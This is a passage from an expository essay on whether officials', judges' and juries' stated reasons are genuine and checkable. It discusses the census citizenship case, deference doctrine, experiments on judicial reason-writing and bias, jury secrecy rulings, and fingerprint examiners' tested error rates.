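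### The census question

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an agency had been truthful about its reasons, which was not the deciding issue in any of the cases above. The census determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives and affects how the government distributes federal money. Officials asked at least some people about citizenship or birthplace in all but one census between 1820 and 2000, but in 2010 they moved the question to a separate survey of a small sample of households.

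In March 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced in a memo that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the question so it could enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bars states from drawing electoral districts that dilute minority votes. To bring vote-dilution cases, the department's lawyers need to know how many citizens of voting age live in each small area, and the existing survey gave only rough figures.

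The Census Bureau, the statistical agency within Ross's department, advised him to use other agencies' records instead. He replied that the records were missing for more than 10 per cent of the population. Without the question, the Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it asked the question and used records to fill the gaps. The Bureau thought it could make the larger estimate accurately but had not yet built the model.

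The Bureau also predicted that the question would lower the response rate among noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent. It had found that the gap between citizens' and noncitizens' response rates was wider on earlier questionnaires that asked about citizenship than on those that didn't. Ross pointed out that the questionnaires asking about citizenship also asked more than 45 other questions, any of which might have put people off. Chief Justice John Roberts and four conservative colleagues found his decision "reasonable and reasonably explained". Justice Stephen Breyer and three others would have struck it down on the evidence. Roberts thought this would let the Bureau's experts make a choice that Congress had given to the secretary.

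The government would have won on Ross's memo alone. But after the lawsuits began, Ross filed a second memo that disclosed he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that the government must have left documents out of the record, and the trial judge ordered it to produce them. It eventually added more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

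These documents showed that, about a week after taking office, Ross had begun working to reinstate the question, and they contained no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, but thought it his job to "find the best rationale". Ross first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security, and then from the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had personally contacted the attorney general. Their letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's department, and they later declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

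Roberts, now joined by the four liberal justices, concluded that the voting rights rationale "seems to have been contrived". He accepted that a secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, look for allies and have unstated political reasons. But Ross had given only one reason, and it did not explain what he had done. Roberts wrote that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine genuine justifications, and that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". He was the only justice in both majorities, so he alone held that Ross's reason was good enough but not genuine.

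The Court sent the matter back, as it had once done with the SEC's order, so that Ross could try again to justify the question with a genuine reason. But he had only days to do so, because the government had said that it must finalise the census form by the end of June 2019, as the Congressional Research Service noted. In July, President Trump gave up trying to add the question.

### The dissenters

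Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for himself and two others, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He thought a challenger had to show that the stated reason had played no part at all, and that the evidence showed at most that Ross had other reasons too. A senior civil rights official had drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five more of its lawyers had reviewed it. The department had an obvious reason to decline the meeting, since the Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out of the request. Ross had also changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau, which Thomas thought would be odd if the stated reason were a pretence.

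Thomas also warned that opponents of almost any important policy could make the same accusation. He cited the 2015 rules on internet providers. A dissenting member of the communications regulator had said his colleagues adopted them only because President Obama told them to. Justice Samuel Alito went further and denied that judges may ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons" (quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*).

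Thomas is right that much of this was ordinary politics. His account is weakest on the order of events, because the policy director was looking for a rationale before anyone had suggested voting rights. Courts have since made similar findings. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the Trump administration had used antisemitism as a "smokescreen" when it cut off more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard. The government appealed.

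### Whether the reasons have to be real

Legal scholars disagree about what judges look for in such cases. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that judges want motivating reasons, the considerations that officials actually acted on. Some defenders of opaque algorithms say that human brains are just as opaque. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that people ask an official what considerations she acted on, not for an account of her neurons, and can criticise her answer because they reason in much the same way as she does.

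They imagine an official who turns down a claim for benefits. When the claimant asks why, she tells him who appointed her, under which law, and how careful she is to avoid bias. He may find this reassuring, but he still doesn't know why he lost. A sound formal procedure therefore doesn't replace a reason that concerns his own case.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite the census ruling in support, but they misread it when they claim that the Court refused to inspect the normative reasons for Ross's decision, those that really counted in its favour. Roberts spent several pages on whether the evidence supported the decision before he turned to whether Ross had been candid, though he asked only whether the choice was reasonable, not whether it was the best one.

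Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, argue the opposite, that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters. They argue that people's motives are hidden and that people tend to fit explanations to their decisions afterwards. In their view, if any motives matter, they are the institution's, and an official explaining a decision has to reconstruct those rather than report her own.

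The census case is difficult for them too, because Ross lost even though a majority of the justices thought his reason was good enough. But they have a point about institutions. Nobody established why Ross wanted the question, and the Supreme Court had blocked the order that would have made him testify. The justices relied instead on what his department had done, which they could trace in its documents.

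A contrived reason, like a bribed judge's polished opinion, also doesn't help people predict what officials will do next. Ross's staff had already approached two other offices and would probably have kept looking if the civil rights lawyers had also refused.

### An agency's reading of the law

Judges have a different test when the dispute is about what a law means. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), seven workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for the nights they spent on site in case of fire. The federal official in charge of wage law thought that such time should generally count as work, except for the hours spent sleeping and eating. Justice Jackson wrote that judges did not have to follow the official but could learn from him. The weight of the official's opinion would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the matter, how valid his reasoning was, whether the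 opinion was consistent with what he said at other times, and anything else that gave it "power to persuade".

A 1984 case called *Chevron* strengthened agencies' position by requiring judges to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law by the agency in charge of it, even if they preferred another. The Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. The majority still cited *Skidmore* with approval, and said that an agency's view could be especially helpful if it rested on facts within the agency's expertise, or if officials had adopted it when the law was new and kept to it since.

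A year later, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Court held that a trial judge was not bound by the communications regulator's view that a law against junk faxes did not cover faxes received through online services. The judge should still give that view appropriate respect, the Court said.

It is unclear how much difference this respect makes. Justice Antonin Scalia once called Jackson's test an empty truism, since any sensible judge listens to well-informed people. If a judge can fully assess the agency's argument, she will agree or disagree with it, and the test adds nothing. It matters more when she can't tell which side has the better argument, because she can still see whether officials addressed the obvious objections and whether they changed their position when a new president took office.

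### Numbers in place of judgement

Agencies can also respond to distrust by giving up some of their discretion. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict numerical rules when powerful outsiders doubt their judgement. His main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. In 1936 Congress decided that the federal government should pay for a flood control project only if its benefits, whoever received them, exceeded its estimated costs. At first the Corps had considerable freedom in estimating benefits and costs. For example, it could count the value of crops saved from flooding and make its own assumptions about how often floods would come.

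Then electricity companies, railways and rival agencies began to attack the Corps's figures. The Bureau of Reclamation, which built dams in the West, and the Department of Agriculture each counted benefits in their own way, and each could make its own projects look better. Officials from the agencies tried to agree on common methods, and in 1950 they published proposed rules. Porter contrasts the Corps with the French state engineers, who also calculated costs and benefits but belonged to a secure and respected elite. They could use the numbers as an aid to judgement because few outsiders could challenge them.

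Rules of this kind let outsiders check the arithmetic and compare dams, and make it harder for an engineer to favour a project quietly. But someone still has to choose the figures that go into the calculation. In 2000 a Corps economist, Donald Sweeney, alleged that his superiors had altered a study to justify building longer locks on the upper Mississippi, which would cost about $1 billion. The Army's inspector general found that officials had manipulated the analysis. Anyone who had only the published version would have seen nothing wrong with the calculation, and it took an insider with the internal documents to expose the manipulation.

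## Judges who must give reasons and juries who need not

When an American federal judge decides a case without a jury, the rules require her to state the facts she has found and her conclusions of law. If the losing side appeals, the appeal judges work from that statement, the transcript and the exhibits. Nobody searches the trial judge's own files, as the Army's inspector general could search the Corps's.

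Appeal judges decide questions of law, such as what a statute means, for themselves. Babic and colleagues describe the factual record as "frozen" on appeal. The appeal judges hear no witnesses and must accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong. They are most reluctant to question her view of who told the truth, because she watched the witnesses testify.

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that appeal judges may not reject a trial judge's plausible account of the evidence merely because they would have weighed it differently. A town in North Carolina had appointed a man to run its recreation programme instead of the only woman who applied. The trial judge found that the selection committee had discriminated against her, but an appeal court reweighed the evidence and reversed him. The Supreme Court reinstated his ruling.

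The trial judge announced the result in a short memorandum, then asked the woman's lawyer to propose detailed findings to support it. The justices criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but held that even copied findings count as the judge's own.

An appeal can correct mistakes of law and findings that the evidence plainly contradicts, but it is much less likely to catch prejudice against a person. A judge who distrusts a witness because of his accent can write that the witness seemed evasive, and little in the transcript will show otherwise.

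### What reasons are supposed to do

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, read the legal literature as giving reason-giving four purposes. One is to improve the decision, since a judge who knows she must explain herself should take more care and avoid a result she can't defend. Another is due process. A litigant who knows why he lost can look for the weak point in the ruling and estimate whether an appeal is worth the money.

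By giving reasons, a judge also shows respect for the person judged, treating him as someone who is owed an explanation. This matters even if he has no appeal left and can only criticise the ruling in public. Reasons also support the judge's authority. People accept a ruling more readily if they can see the grounds for it. In giving a reason, the judge also usually states a rule wider than the case, which guides other people and limits what the judge can say in later cases.

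Some effects of requiring judges to give reasons don't depend on the judge's sincerity. A litigant can appeal against a contrived reason as well as a real one, and a well-written opinion may lead people to accept even a biased ruling. Whether giving reasons improves the decision depends on how writing them affects the judge's thinking.

### Writing as a discipline

Many judges believe that writing changes their minds. They say that an opinion sometimes "won't write", so they have to change the reasoning or even the result. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who thought that reasoning that seems sound in the head may look half-baked on paper. These are judges' descriptions of their own thinking, so Liu set out to test them.

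He recruited 145 serving judges at a training course in Zhejiang, China. They read about a woman whom three men had robbed. As the men fled on a motorcycle, she chased them in her car and hit them, and one later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far, which would be manslaughter. Half of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money came from a bribe, which had no bearing on self-defence and would be dealt with in a separate trial.

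Liu had some judges decide at once, others write their reasons first, and the rest wait a minute before deciding. The table gives the average sentence in years.

| | Not told of the bribe | Told of the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Decided at once | 0.74 | 2.04 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Waited one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The bribe nearly tripled the average sentence among judges who decided at once, but added about four months among those who wrote first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who wrote first were also less confident in their decisions (64 per cent on average, compared with 72), which Liu takes as a sign that they had begun to doubt their first reaction.

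In a second case, a theft, half the judges learned that the defendant had recently left prison for an earlier theft, which Chinese law requires judges to count against him. Learning this added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first, so writing reasons didn't simply make them ignore what they had read.

These results should be read with caution because each group had only about two dozen judges, and the evidence that writing weakened the effect of the bribe did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A minute's wait worked about as well as writing, which suggests that the judges mainly benefited from stopping to think. Those who decided at once took less than three and a half minutes on average. A judge in a three-week trial has much longer to think, and may have made up her mind before she writes anything.

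In another experiment, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their anonymous opinions in class. This made no detectable difference to the judges' decisions. Writing an opinion may matter more than expecting others to read it, although an anonymous classroom discussion is a mild threat compared with a public reversal on appeal.

The published article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), adds a test in which judges left the reasons for someone else to write, as many judges do with their law clerks. Delegating the writing reinforced their biases. Liu and Li (2024) studied a similar arrangement at a court in Shenzhen, where judges decide first, a language model drafts reasoning for that result, and the judges revise the draft. Liu and Li expected this to strengthen the judges' first views, but their experiment gave mixed results.

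Writing down their reasons may also keep judges closer to the letter of the law. *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four experiments that included cases where a formal rule conflicted with fairness. According to Bar-Ilan University's research summary, *Judicial Decision Making*, written justifications led to more formalistic decisions. This improves decisions only when the rule should take priority over fairness.

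### Opinions that omit what swayed the judge

A judge can give careful reasons that omit what influenced her decision. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, describes an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016), who gave judges an appeal based on a real case from an international tribunal. They varied the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics and whether a precedent favoured him. The characteristics changed the rate at which judges upheld the decision against him by up to 45 per cent, while the precedent had no such effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed law and policy but not the defendant's characteristics.

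Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most of them say that precedent plays a marginal role at best. But Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that judges spent more time reading precedents than statutes, and that the precedents seemed to influence them significantly, though the judges rarely mentioned them. A judge with no prejudice to hide can therefore leave a consideration out of an opinion because professional rules exclude it.

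For *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) gave serving Chinese judges cases that differed only in a legally irrelevant detail, then compared their decisions and reasons. In one case, a landlord had delayed a tenant's move-in date. Katz reports that judges awarded the tenant more compensation if they had read that the landlord had poor moral character.

The judges justified such differences with ordinary legal tools. They interpreted vague standards to suit the result, and they found or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it. They also drew different conclusions from the same facts. Unbiased judges have to use these tools too, so a reader can't tell from their use that an opinion is biased. Liu and Li conclude that reasoned opinions do not guarantee that judges are transparent or trustworthy.

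Only the comparison between groups exposed the bias. A litigant sees only the judge's opinion in his own case, and he can't find out what the judge would have written in the same case for a more likeable litigant.

Judges do not always give in to sympathy, however. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and only weak evidence that the law did.

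Katz tested 339 legal practitioners on four disputes about the meaning of a rule. One was whether leaving out containers of drinking water counted as littering, and Katz varied whether the water was for hikers or for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected the practitioners' decisions in two of the four disputes, even when their written reasons didn't mention the varied detail. The effect was smaller when Katz told them to apply the plain meaning of the words rather than to consider the legislature's intention or the best policy.

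### The parole boards before lunch

The best-known study of irrelevant influences on judges examined when they made their rulings, not the reasons they gave. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards led by eight experienced judges. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and returned to about 65 per cent after a break (as summarised in Glöckner 2016, *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*). Danziger and his colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was.

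This explanation works only if stronger and weaker cases were equally likely to come up at any point in a session. To check this, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard examined another 227 decisions and interviewed lawyers and a judge from a parole panel for *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011). They found that the boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and his colleagues ran new analyses and maintained that the breaks still mattered.

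Glöckner showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. Suppose a judge can tell from the file that a case will take a while, so he leaves it until after lunch and fits in a short one first. The last rulings before the break will then be mostly refusals, even if hunger and tiredness have no effect on him. Collins notes in *The “effect is too large” heuristic* that the simulated drop in favourable rulings was about as large as the original one.

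Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* goes further and argues that the drop is too big to have a psychological cause. These doubts matter outside psychology because people often cite hungry judges as an argument for using AI in law, as Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*. The study can't support a claim that judges hide their hunger behind legal reasons, because it compared outcomes with the time of day, and critics have given good grounds to doubt that hunger explains the link.

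### Explaining a choice one did not make

Psychologists have better evidence that people can be sincere and wrong about their own reasons, which they call confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers at a stall to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had any effect.

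Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices as an observer would, by naming something that would usually be a good reason for the choice. On this account, someone who says she chose a pair of stockings for its knit is applying a reasonable theory about why people buy stockings. People will often be right about their reasons, but only because the theory happens to fit.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some rounds the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

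Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried this with moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with statements about moral principles and current political issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements before discussing the answers with them. About 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

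A court judgment differs greatly from the choices in these experiments. The shoppers were comparing items with no real difference between them, and the people judging faces had nothing at stake and only seconds to decide. A judge has studied a record, and lawyers on both sides have told her what would be wrong with each result. The experiments show that a person can explain a choice fluently and sincerely even when the explanation isn't what led them to it, though they don't show that stated reasons never cause decisions. A reader should therefore not treat the fluency of an opinion as evidence of how the judge reached it.

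A judge's written reasons are useful mainly because others can check them, even if she is mistaken about what led her to her decision. If she writes that a contract required 30 days' notice, an appeal court can read the contract to see whether it did.

### Verdicts without reasons

A criminal jury in England or the United States deliberates in private and usually says only "guilty" or "not guilty", without giving reasons. The usual defence of secrecy is that jurors speak more freely if nobody will report what they said, and that losing parties would otherwise harass them for grounds to reopen the case.

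A jury disbands after its verdict, so nobody needs its reasons to predict what it will decide next. The public has to trust the procedure for assembling and guiding juries. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note that jurors' deliberation with one another restrains their judgment in place of a duty to explain the verdict.

The formal procedure starts with officials summoning potential jurors at random from lists such as the electoral roll. In the United States, the judge and lawyers then question them and remove those with an obvious stake or bias. Rules of evidence keep out material that jurors might give too much weight, such as rumours and many earlier convictions. A judge sitting alone often has to read such material to decide whether to exclude it, and then disregard whatever she excludes. Katz cites studies in which judges, like laypeople, found it hard to ignore irrelevant information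 even when told to.

Many jurors do not fully understand the judge's instructions on what the prosecution must prove. In a 2010 study for the British Ministry of Justice, Cheryl Thomas showed 797 jurors the same simulated trial with the same oral instructions. More than half thought the instructions were easy to understand, but only 31 per cent fully understood them in the legal terms the judge used. A written summary raised this to 48 per cent.

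Voting rules make jurors respond to one another's views. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court required a unanimous jury to convict anyone of a serious crime, ending convictions by ten votes to two in Louisiana and Oregon. English judges may accept a majority of ten to two if the jury can't agree after a reasonable time. Under a unanimity rule, the majority has to persuade a lone doubter or wear her down to get its verdict, and people outside the jury room can't tell which happened.

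The best-known evidence on how juries perform is Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). They asked the presiding judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. The judge and the jury agreed in about 78 per cent of cases, and in most of the others the jury was more lenient. This suggests that jurors follow the evidence much as judges do. The agreement rate can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the judge and jury may both have been wrong, and in most trials nobody can establish the truth independently.

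Liu suggests that jurors should write down their reasons before they deliberate, and that these reasons should never be published. Jurors might then get whatever discipline writing provides without giving up secrecy. But his evidence comes from judges, and he hesitates to draw policy conclusions from it.

### What a convicted person must be able to understand

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether unexplained verdicts are fair. Richard Taxquet had stood trial in Liège with seven others over the 1991 murder of the politician André Cools. The presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury. The four that concerned Taxquet asked, in general terms, whether he was guilty of murder and attempted murder and whether he had planned them. The jury answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

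The European Court of Human Rights allowed juries to convict without giving reasons, as they do in many countries, but held that the accused and the public must be able to understand why a jury convicted. Clear instructions from the judge, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal can make up for the missing reasons.

Taxquet did not have enough information to understand the jury's verdict. The questions did not refer to specific facts about what he had done, and the indictment did not say which evidence supported which charge. With eight defendants on trial, he could not work out what part the jury thought he had played, or why it had distinguished between him and the others. He could appeal only on points of law. The judges unanimously found that his trial had been unfair.

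Belgium had by then changed its law so that these courts had to state their main reasons. In *Judge v. United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court rejected a similar complaint about a Scottish jury, which also gave no reasons. The court found that the charges, the judge's instructions and the right of appeal provided enough explanation. These safeguards let a convicted person work out what the jury must have accepted, but not whether a juror accepted it because of the evidence.

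### When a court may ask what jurors said

Common-law judges have long refused to hear jurors testify against their own verdicts. In 1785 the English judge Lord Mansfield rejected the testimony of two jurors who swore that their jury had decided by chance. Much as courts avoid questioning officials about their thinking, American federal rules still bar testimony about what jurors said or thought during deliberations, with narrow exceptions such as outside influence. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to let a defendant question jurors after two of them reported that members of the jury had been drinking, taking drugs and sleeping during the trial.

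The Court made an exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017). A jury had convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of harassing two teenage sisters and of unlawful sexual contact. Two jurors later told his lawyer that a third, a former police officer, had said he believed the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. He had also dismissed the alibi witness as an illegal immigrant, although the witness had testified that he was in the country lawfully.

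Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the eight justices, held that a judge must be able to consider such evidence if a juror clearly stated that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The statement must tend to show that racial bias was a significant motive for the juror's vote, so an offhand remark is not enough.

Kennedy explained why the usual safeguards might miss this kind of bias. The lawyers and the judge had asked the prospective jurors whether they could be fair, and nobody had admitted to prejudice. Such general questions rarely expose racism, and more pointed ones may make it worse. Jurors can report misconduct before the verdict, but it is hard to accuse a fellow juror of bigotry and then keep deliberating with him.

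In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito asked why the Constitution should protect a defendant from a racist juror but not from one who was drunk or who hated him for some other reason. The majority answered that racial bias does particular damage to the justice system. That explains why the Court made an exception for racial bias, but Alito was right that the unfairness to a defendant could be just as great in those other cases.

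The exception also applies only if a juror says what moved him and another juror reports it. If the former police officer had said only that he found the alibi unconvincing, his two colleagues would have had nothing to tell the lawyer.

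## Fingerprint examiners: trusting a method by its tested error rate

Unlike a juror who hides a bad reason for convicting, a fingerprint examiner may be willing to explain why she thinks two prints match but unable to do so fully. She can point to places where a ridge ends or splits in both prints. But examiners rely on expertise rather than a quantitative standard to decide how much similarity is enough, as Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*.

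The usual American procedure is called ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner first studies the latent print, the mark from the crime scene, and decides whether it is clear enough to use, since latent prints are often smudged or incomplete. She then compares it with a print taken from a known person. She may conclude that the same finger made both, that different fingers did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. If she declares a match, a second examiner checks it.

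In 2004, after train bombings in Madrid killed nearly 200 people, an FBI examiner matched a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in detention before Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man. The FBI had cited more than a dozen points of similarity, so the stated reasons looked strong. The formal procedure had also worked as designed, except that the examiners who confirmed the match knew the first one's conclusion.

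### What judges ask about a method

For much of the twentieth century, American judges let experts use a new technique if specialists in the field generally accepted it, a test that came from the 1923 case *Frye*. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* recounts that a Florida court was still considering this test in 1988, when prosecutors first offered expert testimony on DNA in an American criminal trial.

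The U.S. Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea. Their experts had reanalysed published studies and concluded that the drug could cause such defects, but the trial judge excluded this testimony because the method was not generally accepted. The Court held that judges must decide whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. They can ask whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. The Court said judges should focus on the method, not on the conclusions it produces.

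*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) showed that a judge can't always assess an expert's method separately from the conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who smoked, blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed a different cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of the chemicals. Animal studies are a respectable method, but the Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion.

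Neither case settled what to do about experts who rely mainly on experience. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must check their reliability too. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the engineer Dennis Carlson examined it. He believed that a burst tyre must have had a defect unless it showed at least two of four signs of under-inflation or overloading. This tyre was bald in places and showed all four signs to some degree, but Carlson judged them too slight to count. The justices accepted that an expert can learn a lot by looking at and feeling a tyre. The issue was whether Carlson could reliably use this approach to explain this particular failure, and they upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony.

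Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that expert testimony help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. Many courts had been leaving such questions to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules. The amendment also makes it harder for an expert to claim more than her method supports, for example by telling a jury that a subjective comparison is 100 per cent certain.

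Fingerprints were an awkward case under *Daubert* because courts had accepted them for most of a century and almost nobody had measured the error rate. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, barred examiners from telling a jury that two prints matched. The FBI responded with evidence that its examiners almost never failed their annual tests. An examiner with long experience at Scotland Yard testified that the tests were so easy that his colleagues would laugh at them. Pollak agreed that the tests were not very demanding, but he had seen no evidence that FBI examiners made many mistakes. In March he reversed his ruling and let them testify to matches.

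### Testing examiners on prints with known sources

A black-box study is meant to catch the mistakes that such easy tests would miss. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the U.S. Justice Department, defines it as a study that measures how accurate a method's results are without information on how people reached them. An FBI committee recommended a black-box study after the Mayfield error.

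Ulery and his colleagues recruited 169 practising examiners with a median of ten years' experience. The researchers used prints collected under controlled conditions, so they knew which finger had made each one. They assembled 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers, and gave each examiner about 100. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for similar-looking prints. Examiners worked alone, had several weeks to finish, and could not return to earlier answers.

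In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners declared six false matches, a false positive rate of about 0.15 per cent. When the prints came from the same finger, the examiners wrongly concluded that the prints came from different fingers in 7.5 per cent of comparisons. These figures exclude latent prints that the examiner had judged too poor to support a match, but include comparisons called inconclusive.

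Examiners were poor judges of their own record. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* reports that 85 per cent wrongly ruled out a true source at least once in its test, although 65 per cent had said they knew of no such error since their training. Years of experience were not significantly related to accuracy. A lawyer who asked an examiner about her experience and past mistakes would have learned little about her accuracy on the test.

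No two examiners made the same false match, and on five of the six pairs a large majority correctly said that the prints came from different fingers. A second examiner who did not know the first one's decision would therefore probably have caught these errors. The match in the Mayfield case was not checked in this way.

A computer simulation gives another reason to keep examiners' judgements separate. In Huang's *Track Records*, simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, and they can all see how accurate each other's predictions have been. One group learns only from its own tosses, while members of the other also adopt some of the opinions of those with the best records. The second group ends up less accurate, and its most respected members are less likely to be its best, because the group settles too early on the views of a few individuals. This is a simple model of researchers,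 not of a crime laboratory, but a laboratory that showed examiners its top scorer's answer before they had looked at the prints could have the same problem.

### How far the results reach

In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that black-box studies are the only way to establish the validity of a method that depends on an examiner's judgement. The council found two properly designed studies of fingerprint examination and concluded from them that the method was valid in principle, but that its false positive rate was substantial and probably higher than jurors expected.

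PCAST excluded inconclusive answers when it calculated the error rate, because a jury hears about a match only when an examiner has reached a conclusion. In the FBI-funded study by Ulery's team, that left six errors in 3,628 comparisons, or about 1 in 600. To allow for chance, PCAST also gave the highest plausible rate given the data, 1 in 306.

The second study, *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* by Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, found a much higher error rate. Its examiners made 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or about 1 in 24, and PCAST put the upper limit at 1 in 18. As many as 35 of the false matches may have been clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger, and without them the rate falls to 1 in 137. Leaving them out makes sense if the figure is meant to measure how well examiners compare ridges, but a clerical error could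 still send the wrong person to prison.

The FBI complained that PCAST had invented its own criteria for a good study and ignored published research that did not meet them. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations. PCAST had the better argument about error rates, because other kinds of research can't show how often an examiner looking at a smudged print will be wrong. They can still support parts of the method, for instance by showing how much ridges vary between fingers.

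Other critics thought the studies made examiners look too good. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that studies should count an "inconclusive" answer as an error when the print contains enough detail to decide. Counting these answers as errors would not change how often examiners declare false matches, and an inconclusive answer can't by itself convict anyone. The more serious worry is that examiners who know they are being tested may answer "inconclusive" to a hard pair that they would have called a match at work. Most participants in Ulery's study were volunteers, and all knew it was a test.

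Later results are broadly similar. When the same team retested 72 of the examiners after seven months, the examiners repeated about nine in ten of their matches and none of their false matches. A larger follow-up, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), used prints found by searching the FBI's newer, bigger database, where close look-alikes should be more common. Examiners declared a false match on about 0.2 per cent of the pairs from different fingers, and one participant made most of these errors.

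### What a reported match is worth

The chance that a reported match is right depends partly on how likely it was, before the comparison, that the suspect left the print. A false positive rate of 0.15 per cent therefore does not mean that a reported match has a 99.85 per cent chance of being right.

Suppose 1,001 people had equal access to a building and one of them left a print on a window. Police pick one of the 1,001 at random and compare that person's prints with the one on the window. Before the comparison, the odds that they have the right person are 1 to 1,000. A match multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which here is the rate of true matches divided by the rate of false ones.

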